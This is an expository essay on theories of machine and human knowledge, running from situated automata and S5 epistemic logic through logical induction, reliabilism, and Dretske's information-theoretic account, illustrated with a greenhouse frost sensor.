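The jammed sensors suggest that knowledge depends partly on how an agent is connected to the world. In the 1980s, computer scientists who worked on robots and networks proposed defining a machine's knowledge entirely by how its state varies with its environment, without reference to belief or justification.

### Stored sentences and correlated states

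Researchers in artificial intelligence had usually held that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains sentences that state or imply the fact. Davis and Morgenstern, in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, illustrate this with a memory containing the sentences "Kermit is a frog" and "if Kermit is a frog, then Kermit is green and croaks". The machine knows that Kermit croaks, though it has no separate sentence for this. A frost sensor that stores no sentences knows nothing on this view.

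Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, thought this a very limited conception of knowledge and contrasted it with the "situated-automata" approach. An automaton is a machine that moves between states according to fixed rules, and "situated" means that the theory considers the machine together with its surroundings. The designer uses logic to describe how the machine's states correspond to conditions in the world, but the machine itself need not contain any logic.

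The motive was partly practical, because a robot has to respond to its surroundings continuously and fast. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) thought that a robot would often be too slow if it had to derive facts from a database while keeping the database up to date. Their solution was to do the reasoning before the robot runs. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quote an example of how Rosenschein and Kaelbling's program Ruler does this. The designer tells Ruler what an input means ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), adds that rain makes the ground wet and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out, and asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. Ruler works out a suitable circuit. If the circuit also has an input for sunshine, it needs only one bit of memory, which switches on when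 it rains and off when the sun comes out. The circuit contains no statement that rain makes the ground wet, but the output bit still has the right meaning.

Rosenschein proved that machines built this way stay correct. The initial state matches the world, and if the state and the input are correct at one moment, the updated state will be correct at the next. The proof assumes that the inputs are correct, so if bit 1 sticks on during a drought, the output bit will be on while the ground is dry.

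### Runs, global states and local states

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), gave a general version of the definition for any system of interacting components. It uses four terms:

- A component's local state is its complete internal condition at one moment.
- A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of every component.
- A run is a complete description of one way the system could develop over time, with a global state for each moment.
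- A system is a set of runs.

A component knows a fact φ in global state s if and only if φ is true in every global state of the system in which the component has the same local state as it has in s. If we write s ~ᵢ t to mean that component i has the same local state in s and t, then

i knows φ at s if and only if φ is true at every t such that s ~ᵢ t.

Fagin and colleagues assume for simplicity that the environment stays the same throughout a run. We can therefore treat each night at the greenhouse as a separate run, either with frost or without it.

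### What the frost sensor knows

Our sensor sometimes misses a frost and sometimes sounds a false alarm, so the system contains four kinds of night: frost with an alarm, frost with silence, no frost with an alarm, and no frost with silence. Suppose there is frost and the alarm sounds. The sensor is in the same local state during a false alarm, when there is no frost, so it doesn't know that there is frost. It doesn't know that there is no frost either, since that is false. The controller receives only the sensor's signal, so on this definition neither of them knew about the frost in the empty greenhouse.

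The result changes if we leave out the runs in which the sensor errs. *Information as Correlation vs. Information as Range* (van Benthem, 2005) uses a similar example to show that one thing carries information about another only if some combinations of their states never occur. The table applies this to the sensor.

| Nights that the model includes | What the sensor knows during an alarm | What it knows during silence |
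|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | Neither frost nor no frost | Neither frost nor no frost |
| All except false alarms | There is frost | Neither frost nor no frost |
| Only nights without errors | There is frost | There is no frost |

Whether the sensor knows that there is frost depends on which runs the modeller includes. One engineer may include nights when damp gets into the wiring, while another leaves them out because the casing is sealed. The two can then disagree about what the sensor knows even if they agree about everything that happens in the greenhouse tonight.

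It is hard to say which set of runs is the right one. If we include every physically possible run, hardly any instrument knows anything, because almost any instrument could fail. If we include only tonight's actual run, the sensor knows every fact about the weather that stays true all night. This is not much of a problem for a designer, who gets a guarantee that an alarm means frost if the greenhouse behaves as modeled. But anyone asking whether the sensor really knows there is frost still has to decide which runs to include, and the definition doesn't specify that.

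Whether a machine knows something also depends on how the modeller describes its local states. Suppose damp wiring causes every false alarm. If we describe the sensor's state only as "alarm" or "silence", the sensor doesn't know that there is frost. But a complete description would presumably include whether the wiring is damp. An alarm with dry wiring occurs only when there is frost, so under this description a sensor in that state does know that there is frost. The controller still doesn't, because it receives the same signal whether the wiring is damp or dry.

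Two components can also know something together that neither knows alone. Suppose we keep the simpler description of the sensor and add a meter that detects damp in the wiring. Neither the sensor nor the meter knows that there is frost, but there is frost in every global state in which the alarm is sounding and the meter reads "dry". Fagin and colleagues call this implicit knowledge, and later writers call it distributed knowledge. Pooling the states of the sensor and the controller adds no knowledge, since the controller's state only repeats the sensor's.

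The definition also does not depend on what causes what. The heater is on in every global state in which the alarm is sounding, so the sensor knows that the heater is on, even though the heater does not affect the sensor.

### The S5 axioms

Knowledge in this sense obeys a system of modal logic called S5. (Modal logic deals with expressions such as "necessarily" and "knows that".) In words, its principles are:

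1. A component knows every logical truth.
2. If a component knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ.
3. If a component knows φ, then φ is true.
4. If a component knows φ, it knows that it knows φ (positive introspection).
5. If a component doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't know φ (negative introspection).

The last three principles follow from the definition. For a component in global state s, let G be the set of all global states in which it has the same local state. The component knows φ at s if φ is true in every state in G. Since s is in G, anything the component knows at s is true at s, which is the third principle.

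For positive introspection, suppose φ is true throughout G. The component has the same local state at every global state in G, so the group to check at each one is again G, and the component knows φ there. "The component knows φ" is therefore true throughout G, which by definition means that the component knows that it knows φ.

Negative introspection works the same way. If φ is false somewhere in G, then "the component doesn't know φ" is true at every t in G, because the group we have to check at each t is still G.

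It follows that our imperfect sensor knows that it doesn't know whether there is frost. This means only that the sensor is equally uninformative every time it is in that state, so it doesn't imply self-awareness. People often lack this ability to know that they don't know something, which is called negative introspection. In Davis and Morgenstern's example, someone firmly convinced that the world is flat doesn't know that it is flat, because it isn't, but has no way of recognizing that they don't know. The sensor can't be in that position, because the definition doesn't attribute any convictions to it that could be false.

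### A consistent state of knowledge that two robots can't reach

Some combinations of knowledge are consistent with S5 but can never arise in certain systems. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe their environment separately and then exchange honest messages, without ever forgetting anything. All that matters about the environment is whether it is raining in San Francisco. Suppose that Alice doesn't know whether it is raining, but does know that one of these is the case:

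- it is raining, and Bob knows that it is raining; or
- it is not raining, and Bob doesn't know that it is not raining.

This isn't contradictory, but the robots can't get into such a state. Suppose they did on a dry day. Then neither robot knows that it is dry. Bob could honestly send "I don't know that it is raining", and Alice could rule out the first possibility and conclude that it is dry.

But if neither robot can rule out rain on its own, they can't rule it out by talking to each other, because they made their observations independently. If Alice's observations could have occurred in the rain, and so could Bob's, then both sets could have occurred together in the rain. The robots therefore can't reach this state on a dry day. It must be raining whenever Alice is in the local state described, so she knows it is raining, which contradicts our assumption that she doesn't.

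Fagin and colleagues then describe three situations in which the "impossible" state does arise. In one, the fact in question is whether the communication line between the robots is working, rather than the weather. Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it and so knows that the line works. Alice doesn't know whether the message arrived, but does know that if the line is down, Bob can't tell whether it is down or Alice sent nothing. The earlier argument fails because Bob couldn't send the message "I don't know that the line is working" over a broken line.

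Another version adds a separate, perfectly reliable line from Bob to Alice, so that Bob can send that message. The argument still fails, because when "Hello" arrives, the robots can learn something about the line that wasn't in their combined observations.

In the remaining case, Alice knows that Bob will always remember that it is raining but may forget that it is dry. On a rainy day, Bob reports knowing whether it is raining, and then reports not knowing that it is dry. As far as Alice can tell, either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob has forgotten. This case is fairly realistic, since a machine with limited memory can't in general keep a record of every message it has sent and received.

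S5 is incomplete for any system in which the components never forget, they begin with independent observations of the environment, and the environment doesn't affect what happens afterwards. Such systems need the further axiom that when the components' combined knowledge rules out a possible state of the environment, at least one component must already have ruled it out alone. If we drop any one of the three conditions, every state of knowledge consistent with S5 can arise in some system. What a machine could know therefore depends on how much it remembers and how its environment can interfere with it, for example whether frost can break the wire between the sensor and the controller.

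### A definition for designers

A thing can know facts in this sense without beliefs, language or consciousness. In *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues admit that it may seem strange to say that a wire knows facts, but they consider it useful. The 1986 paper calls this definition "external". A component can't answer questions from what it knows in this sense, and the designer uses the concept to reason about the system.

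Designers find this definition of knowledge useful because what a component knows limits what it can reliably do. The controller's action depends only on its local state. If the grower insists that the heater must never come on without frost, there must be frost in every global state in which the controller is in its heating state. By definition, the controller must then know there is frost whenever it heats. While the sensor gives false alarms, the only program that can meet this requirement is one that never turns on the heater.

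Davis and Morgenstern describe a more surprising result, due to Halpern and Yoram Moses. Two generals can defeat an enemy only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers who may not get through. No plan for exchanging messages can guarantee that both will attack, even if every messenger happens to arrive. If the last message in the plan affects whether its recipient attacks, the sender can't know what the other general will do, because he can't know that the message arrived.

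However, the definition omits too much to capture what we ordinarily mean by knowledge. Van Benthem points out that a dot on a radar screen carries the information that a plane is approaching whether or not anyone looks at the screen. An observer knows about the plane only after seeing the dot and understanding what it means. It therefore seems better to say that a component in the right state has information, and to reserve "knowledge" for systems that can use that information.

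The definition doesn't explain error either. In Rosenschein's version, the information in a state is the strongest claim that is true whenever the machine is in that state, so the disjunction problem returns. Treating a false alarm as an error still requires a separate account of what the alarm means.

### Adding probabilities

An alarm that is right 68% of the time is valuable, but on the original definition it gives the sensor no knowledge about the frost at all. A natural extension is to assign a probability to each run and then consider only the runs that fit the component's local state. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) defines an agent's degree of belief in this way:

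degree of belief in φ in local state ℓ = μ(φ | ℓ),

where μ is the prior probability over runs. For the sensor during an alarm, the degree of belief in frost is 0.679, which is what the grower gets from Bayes' rule. The original definition corresponds roughly to a degree of belief of 1, which is also what Fred Dretske required before a signal could carry information. (Mutual information, by contrast, measures how much one variable reveals about another on average.)

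The grower has to calculate the figure of 0.679, but the sensor doesn't calculate anything. The figure describes how alarms are related to frost across the modeller's set of runs. If we moved the sensor to a place where frost comes on 1% of nights, its degree of belief during an alarm would be only 0.16, though nothing inside it would have changed. We wouldn't say that the sensor had become less confident, so calling this belief is odd.

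*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* describes Halpern and Mark Tuttle's method, which gives each moment in a run the probability of that run and then conditions on what the agent considers possible at that moment. This is straightforward in a synchronous system, where every component has access to a clock. Our sensor has no clock, which doesn't matter if frost is equally likely every night. But if frost is more common in January than in April, we also have to decide how to weight the different dates on which the same alarm could sound.

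A more serious difficulty is that probabilities make it harder to design a machine in parts. Without probabilities, if one part carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, together they carry the information that p and q, so engineers can design them separately. Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that this fails for probabilities, because something highly probable given the state of one component may be highly improbable given the states of the others. For example, one alarm makes frost more likely than not, but if a second, independent sensor with the same error rates is silent, the probability of frost returns to 0.10. To solve this, Rosenschein and Michal Irani had the designer set limits on how far certain probabilities can vary when only part of the machine's state is given. Engineers can then combine parts again, but the designer has to supply more assumptions.

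### Logical omniscience

By this definition, a mercury thermometer that always reads correctly knows that the temperature is 20 degrees when it reads 20. Davis and Morgenstern point out that it also knows that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Mathematicians needed a computer to prove this, but it is always true, so it is true whenever the thermometer reads 20. Any knower in this sense knows every mathematical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

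Fagin and colleagues don't consider this controversial for the external notion of knowledge, which concerns what a state guarantees and not what a machine has worked out. This notion is reasonable for thermometers but has a serious defect when computing takes effort. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella mention an attacker on a secure system who can't factor a large number. The number has the same factors in every run, so by the definition anyone who sees the number knows its factors. An engineer using this definition would conclude that the system had no security.

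Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid the problem:

- Explicit lists. The model lists the sentences an agent knows in each possible situation, and the agent knows nothing else.
- Awareness. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation it considers possible and the agent is also aware of φ.
- Algorithmic knowledge. An agent knows φ if its procedure for answering questions returns "yes" when given φ.
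- Impossible worlds. An agent may consider possible some situations that break the laws of logic, so a logical truth can fail in one of them.

These approaches can describe exactly the same states of knowledge if we allow agents for whom no genuinely possible situation remains open. They are no longer equivalent if we require at least one such situation to remain open, as we usually must when we add probabilities.

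Algorithmic knowledge seems the most useful of the four for machines. We can limit the attacker to procedures that run in a realistic amount of time, and it then doesn't know the factors because no such procedure finds them. The modeller can get the same result with a list or a set of topics the agent is aware of, but only by leaving out the factors by hand. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping (2026)* describes the task as balancing how far a model idealizes its agents against the logical abilities it gives them. The algorithmic definition idealizes the thermometer too little, since a thermometer has no procedure for answering questions and so doesn't even know the temperature on that definition.

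### Logical induction

Using degrees of belief doesn't remove the assumption of logical omniscience. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it is true in every possible situation, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything it follows from. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as certain of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

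Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 one day, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 50 cents that day. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of established results. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient method can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only limited losses. A method is efficient, roughly, if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

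*Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the theory, gives an algorithm that meets this condition. It learns many patterns long before it could check the individual cases. Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, with longer and longer proofs. If the reasoner kept pricing the new theorems well below $1, a trader could keep profiting forever by buying each one and waiting for its proof. The prices must therefore approach $1, even if the proofs arrive much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. For claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", the price approaches 10 cents if no efficient method can predict the digits.

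A logical inductor also has to learn introspection, which is automatic and exact in S5. Its beliefs about its own probabilities only become accurate over time. This lets it handle the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly lower than 80 cents, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly higher, since it would then be false. Over a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents.

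*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it has large drawbacks as a description of real machines. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't select what to reason about, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that may be.

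Logical induction is a theory of credence, not knowledge. Suppose a logical inductor hasn't yet calculated a digit of π and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the claim that it isn't a 7. The digit is in fact a 3, so the claim is true, and the probability is reasonable. But the inductor doesn't know that the digit isn't a 7, just as someone who hasn't seen the lottery results doesn't know that their ticket has lost.

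## Knowledge as reliable indication

On the definition that uses local states, a thermometer can know the temperature without believing anything. Several philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s still required a knower to have a belief, but they replaced the usual demand for reasons with a requirement that the belief be connected to the fact as a good thermometer's reading is connected to the temperature.

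### Armstrong's thermometer

One motive for treating knowledge as reliable indication was an old problem about reasons. If people know things only because they have reasons for them, they must presumably know the reasons too, and so need further reasons, without end. In *Non-Inferential Knowledge (1)* (1973), a chapter of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, the Australian philosopher David Armstrong concluded that people must know some things without inferring them from anything. Someone who walks into a hot room, for example, just knows that it is hot. But a lucky guess doesn't rest on reasons either, so Armstrong had to explain how this kind of knowledge differs from a lucky guess.

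He did so by comparing beliefs to thermometer readings. A broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is right whenever the room is at 20 degrees. A good thermometer also reads 20 degrees in that room, but its construction and the laws of nature guarantee that it wouldn't do so at any other temperature. A belief that is merely true resembles the broken thermometer's reading, and knowledge resembles the good one's.

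The following chapter, *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (1973), makes this more precise. Suppose A believes truly, and without inference, that c is J. The belief is knowledge if and only if A has some property H such that

if anyone has H and believes that c is J, then c is J.

The connection has to be law-like, not coincidental. H covers whatever makes A trustworthy on this matter, such as being awake and having normal hearing. Armstrong required that H not be so specific that the same kind of situation could never really occur again. Otherwise, H could describe a single occasion in full detail, and every true belief would count as knowledge. H should also exclude the fact itself, because anyone who is surrounded by frost and believes that there is frost is right, however they came to believe it.

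Suppose the frost sensor's alarm is a belief that there is frost. If damp wiring causes every false alarm, H can be the property of having dry wiring, and an alarm from a dry sensor in frost counts as knowledge. If random electrical noise causes the false alarms, there may be no repeatable condition under which an alarm guarantees frost, and in that case no alarm counts as knowledge. Nobody has to be able to tell whether the wiring is dry, so the theory is externalist, a term Armstrong took from Gregory O'Hair.

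In 1967, Alvin Goldman proposed a simpler externalist theory, in which a person knows a fact when that fact causes their belief in it. The web page *David M. Armstrong* (2012) reproduces a passage in which Armstrong objects that causation isn't enough. He imagined someone so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes them believe they hear a certain sound. When the stimulus happens to be that sound, it causes the belief, but the person doesn't know that they heard it. Similarly, if thunder, birds and frost all set off a sensor's alarm, the alarm doesn't reliably indicate frost, even when frost causes it.

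Armstrong also argued that a law-like connection is sufficient for non-inferential knowledge. His main reason was that it is hard to find anything else such knowledge requires. This is the weaker part of his case, since someone might still find a further requirement.

### Barn facades

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gave up the causal theory because of a different example. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son, naming what they see, and in good light he identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and happens to be looking at a real barn, but he would have called a facade a barn too. Most people who hear about the facades no longer want to say Henry knows he is looking at a barn, even though the barn caused his belief and his evidence is as good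 as it would be anywhere else.

On Goldman's explanation, knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Henry could always have been looking at a facade, but the facades in the district make that possibility relevant. Goldman didn't decide how near facades have to be to do this. He asked whether it would matter if the only facades were in Sweden, or if there had once been a single facade there. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle such questions, and that what the speaker has in mind makes a difference. Armstrong's formula doesn't clearly settle them either. Henry's belief guarantees a barn if H is the property of looking at this particular site, but not if H is the property of driving through this district.

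We can build a similar case in the greenhouse. Suppose the grower has twenty identical sensors, nineteen of which are stuck with their alarms on, and happens to connect the loudspeaker to the one that works. The alarm depends on frost in exactly the right way, but the grower would have believed that there was frost after choosing any of the others. Whether the grower knows seems as doubtful as in Henry's case. (Some philosophers think that Henry does know, since nothing has gone wrong between him and the barn.)

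Only some possible mistakes should count against knowledge. In another of Goldman's examples, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Wolves visit the same field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog, but he can still know that the dachshund is a dog. Goldman therefore counted an alternative only if it would produce the same belief and would look the same to the believer, apart from differences that don't affect the belief. Oscar recognizes the dachshund partly by its long body and droopy ears, which a wolf doesn't have. A barn facade would deceive Henry because it has the features he relies on to recognize a barn.

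### The generality problem

In 1979 Goldman kept justification as a condition on knowledge but explained it in terms of reliability. On his view, called process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. This explains how infants and animals can have justified beliefs without giving reasons. It also means that we could count a process's errors to investigate whether the beliefs it produces are justified.

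To count a process's errors, though, we have to say which process we mean. Every belief comes from a particular sequence of events, which belongs to many types of process, and these types can differ in reliability. Goldman noticed this difficulty himself, and philosophers now call it the generality problem. Suppose frost comes on 40% of January nights and 2% of April nights, and the sensor's error rates are the same all year. The table shows how often a belief in frost based on one of the sensor's alarms would be true under different descriptions of the process.

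| Process that produces the belief | Share of such beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Trusting any alarm from this sensor | 68% |
| Trusting an alarm in January | 93% |
| Trusting an alarm in April | 28% |
| Trusting an alarm from a sensor with dry wiring | 100%, if damp causes every false alarm |

If frost comes on a dry night in April and the alarm sounds, the grower's belief belongs to the first, third and fourth rows. Narrower descriptions don't help, because a process described in enough detail will have occurred only once. Its reliability would then depend only on whether that one belief is true, so justification would add nothing to truth.

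The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that nothing in the world makes one of the descriptions correct. In his version of the barn case, which Zalabardo (2017) quotes and tries to answer in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Barn Facade County has one real barn and 999 facades. The other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, so people who identify barns by sight are unreliable in the county but may be reliable in the state. Facades are common in all the other states, so the same people are unreliable in the country, but real barns predominate in the rest of the world. Brandom asks whether we would have to survey the galaxy to find out what the perceiver knows.

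Zalabardo's answer is to stop looking for the right region. Every facade counts, however far away it is, but in proportion to how likely the perceiver was to be standing in front of it. The 999 facades nearby therefore matter a great deal, and facades in another state hardly matter at all. This is a good answer to Brandom's question about the galaxy. The quantity that Zalabardo thinks should be high is the tracking ratio:

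tracking ratio = P(believes p, given that p is true) / P(believes p, given that p is false).

The ratio could be no higher than about 3 if there were a facade at 30% of the barnless places where Henry might have been looking, but it could be as high as 1,000 if there were a facade at only one such place in a thousand. The measure also excludes the lottery belief, which is a problem for simple reliabilism. People who always believe that their ticket has lost are just as likely to believe it when the ticket has won, so their tracking ratio is 1.

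If someone believes there is frost whenever the alarm sounds, their tracking ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. This equals the alarm's likelihood ratio, so it doesn't depend on how common frost is. At a site where frost comes on 1% of nights, the ratio is still 19, but about five alarms in six are false. Requiring a higher ratio doesn't solve the problem, because it recurs with rarer events. A high tracking ratio may be necessary for knowledge that doesn't rest on reasons, but it hardly seems enough.

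The source of the probabilities is also unclear. Zalabardo assumes for simplicity that only distance affects where Henry might have been, and holds that the laws of nature determine the relevant probabilities. But a stranger wandering through the county is far more likely to end up in front of a facade than a farmer who drives to the same barn every morning. We have to decide how much of this background to include in the description of the case, a choice much like the one that caused the generality problem. Engineers face a milder form of this problem when they test an instrument, and they deal with it by choosing test conditions that resemble the conditions of use.

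### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske started from the single signal and asked what someone can learn from it. In Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his book of 1981, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A gas gauge, for example, carries the information that there is some gas left if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1. Because of the second condition, a signal can't inform anyone of something that they already know.

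These probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence. A thermometer in your room carries information about the temperature there but not about the temperature in the house next door, even if the two are the same, because its reading would not change if the temperature next door did.

On Dretske's theory, an agent knows that s is F if and only if the information that s is F causes or sustains its belief that s is F. The belief must result from the features of the signal that carry this information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If you hear this pattern and it makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, since someone else might have knocked.

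Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1:

1. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that s is both. The probability of both might be only about 0.83.
2. Information should survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Dretske calls this the xerox principle.
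3. Any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link with knowledge. If a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball drawn at random is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

The second reason is that errors accumulate along a chain. Suppose a message passes through ten copying stages, each of which independently preserves it with a probability of 0.95. All ten preserve it with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Each copy seems a good enough guide to the one before, but the last is a poor guide to the original. Only a threshold of 1 prevents this. If every stage has a probability of 1, the whole chain does too, but a long enough chain of less reliable stages will fall below any lower threshold.

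The probability of frost given the frost sensor's alarm is 0.679, well short of 1, so the alarm doesn't carry the information that there is frost, and a grower who believes there is frost because of the alarm doesn't know it. A second sensor raises the probability to 0.976, but no number of independent sensors with these error rates would raise it to 1. If damp causes every false alarm, however, and the grower already knows that the wiring is dry, that knowledge is part of k, and the same alarm does carry the information that there is frost.

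In the barn case the way the barn looks is the signal. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases*, a blog post, works this out for a county with nine facades and one barn. Given only that the object looks like a barn, the probability that it is one is 1/10, so Henry lacks the information and doesn't know. If he already knew which nine were facades, he would know that the remaining one was a barn. Dretske's theory also deals neatly with other cases that have caused trouble. No lottery ticket carries the information that it will lose, however many tickets there are. Gettier's method of deducing a lucky truth from a justified falsehood fails because nothing can carry the information that something false is the case. (Since the theory leaves no room for false information, Dretske needed his separate account of function to explain false belief.)

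If knowledge is reliable indication, a person can know something without knowing that they know it, which is a major difference from the S5 logic of local states. Jäger (2004) explains in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* that someone can see that there is beer in the fridge without having received any information about whether their eyesight is reliable.

Jäger thinks the theory conflicts with another of Dretske's views. According to Dretske, a person can know that an animal is a zebra, and know that a zebra is not a painted mule, without knowing that this animal is not a painted mule. But if the probability that it is a zebra is 1 given how it looks, the probability that it isn't a painted mule is also 1. As long as there was some chance of a painted mule beforehand, the animal's appearance therefore carries the information that it isn't one. Likewise, an alarm that carried the information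 that there was frost would carry the information that it wasn't a false alarm. That is hard to accept when a false alarm would sound the same. Dretske could say that false alarms had a probability of 0 from the start, in which case the alarm gives the grower no new information about them. This saves the definition, but it means the grower's knowledge of frost depends on an assumption that the alarm can't support.

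The Informational Turn finds a counterexample by J. Christopher Maloney more worrying than the other objections. It suggests that the theory is also too permissive in some cases. Bob lives before anyone has discovered that water is H₂O, but he reads it in a science fiction novel and believes it. When a raindrop lands on his hand, it carries the information that there is H₂O there, because water is always H₂O, and Bob comes to believe that there is. Yet he doesn't seem to know it. One reply is that the information didn't cause his belief on its own, since he also relied on an unsupported idea from a novel. That is probably right, but applying it requires a way to tell good background beliefs from bad ones, which justification used to provide.

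### Instruments that always err

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, Suppes objects that real instruments never meet the theory's requirement. Physicists expect some false alarms and some misses from a Geiger counter, and it would be absurd to say that an experiment with one conveyed no information. Dretske thought that an attendant who reads a pressure gauge knows the pressure in the boiler, but according to Suppes the attendant could know at most the reading. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have had a theory of errors whose causes they cannot identify and remove, which is why they report measurements with a standard error.

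Misses are less of a problem for Dretske than Suppes suggests. A counter that fails to detect half the particles can still carry information with every click, as long as it never clicks when no particle is present. Under his definition, false alarms affect whether a click carries information, while misses affect whether silence does. Measurements of continuous quantities are harder for him. The attendant could make a more cautious claim, such as that the pressure is within 5% of the reading, but if errors follow a normal distribution, no such range has a probability of exactly 1.

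Dretske had already tried to answer the worry that nothing is ever certain enough. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, its wires could change their resistance, or a prankster could interfere with it. Engineers who calculate how much information a voltmeter carries treat these conditions as fixed. Dretske calls them channel conditions and gives changes in them a probability of 0. Such changes are irrelevant alternatives, like the facades in Sweden for someone driving in the American Midwest. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty even though it contains air and dust, which don't count as things for that purpose. He accepts that what we hold fixed is partly pragmatic, even arbitrary, and says the same is true of our ordinary concept of knowledge.

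This answer is reasonable for possibilities that hardly ever occur, but it doesn't work for the frost sensor, which gives a false alarm on one frost-free night in twenty. If we treated errors that common as impossible, we could turn almost any guess into knowledge by holding enough fixed. The answer also gives no way to decide borderline cases, so we face the same choice as modellers deciding which runs to include.

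Suppes also rejects the arguments for a probability of 1. He says we should expect information to decay along a chain and that people allow for this, much as they become more doubtful of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises. This is convincing for information as engineers and scientists use it, but less so for knowledge, because someone who receives the tenth copy of a message doesn't know what the original said if the probability that every stage preserved it is 0.60.

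### Information as a change in probability

In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino keeps the idea of information but drops the requirement of certainty. Even if Dretske's channel conditions hold, a signal can leave room for doubt. When a doorbell with intact wires rings, the probability that there is a visitor is still less than 1, because children sometimes press the button and run away.

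Scarantino thinks that Dretske's definition combines two things that we should measure separately. A signal carries incremental information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. The overall support that it gives is the probability that results. He measures the amount of incremental information as

log₂ (probability after the signal / probability before the signal).

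An alarm from our sensor raises the probability of frost from 0.10 to 0.679. It therefore carries log₂ 6.79, or about 2.8 bits, of positive information about frost, and gives frost an overall support of 0.679. Silence lowers the probability to about 0.006, which makes the amount about −4.1 bits. (An alarm was earlier worth 4.2 bits, but that figure measures the change in the odds of frost, not in its probability.)

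The two measures can differ widely. Where frost comes on 1% of nights, an alarm raises the probability of frost to 0.16. That increase is about 4 bits, more than at the original greenhouse, but frost is still unlikely. Dretske's definition requires both an increase and a final probability of 1, so it excludes every signal that is useful but imperfect.

This account suits instruments better because it allows a second sensor to add information and a tenth copy to add less than the first. But Scarantino's information no longer guarantees truth. An alarm on a mild, damp night raises the probability of frost and so carries positive information about it, even though there is no frost. Scarantino accepts that information can occur without truth and doesn't require it to yield knowledge. To define knowledge, we therefore can't just put his notion of information into Dretske's formula. We would have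 to add that the belief is true and that its overall support is high enough, and then explain again why a lottery ticket with a 0.999 chance of losing isn't known to be a loser.

### Parrots, thermometers and reasons

All these theories concern the connection between a belief and a fact. Brandom's main objection is that this connection doesn't separate people from instruments. A parrot can learn to squawk "that's red" when it sees red things, and a thermometer moves its needle when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Brandom points out that they may respond to these stimuli as reliably as a person who reports the same things, but they don't understand what "red" and "70 degrees" mean. He also thinks we lose sight of what observational knowledge is if we class it with the responses of what he calls "merely irritable devices", such as thermostats and land mines.

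We can set out his argument like this:

1. To believe that something is red, one has to apply the concept of red to it.
2. To apply a concept, one has to be able to use the resulting claim in reasoning, both as a premise and as a conclusion.
3. The parrot and the thermometer can't do this.
4. So they have no such beliefs, and therefore no such knowledge.

Unlike the parrot, which only squawks, someone who says that a ball is red can infer that it is colored and that it isn't green, and will take back the claim on learning that the ball is under a red lamp. Similarly, the friend who reads the thermometer aloud can conclude that the pipes might freeze, which the talking thermometer can't do.

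Externalists can accept the conclusion about the thermometer and still reject the second premise. Dretske agrees that voltmeters and thermometers don't know anything, though they carry information. On his view, a system recognizes something only if it responds the same way to one piece of information across many different inputs and ignores the other information in them, which it usually has to learn to do. A child who has learned what birds are responds to the fact that something is a bird, whatever its color, shape or position. A parrot trained on red balls, red cars and red flowers may well satisfy much of this requirement, though it can't give reasons. Dretske's test seems more suitable for animals and infants, whose beliefs we would otherwise have to deny or explain differently.

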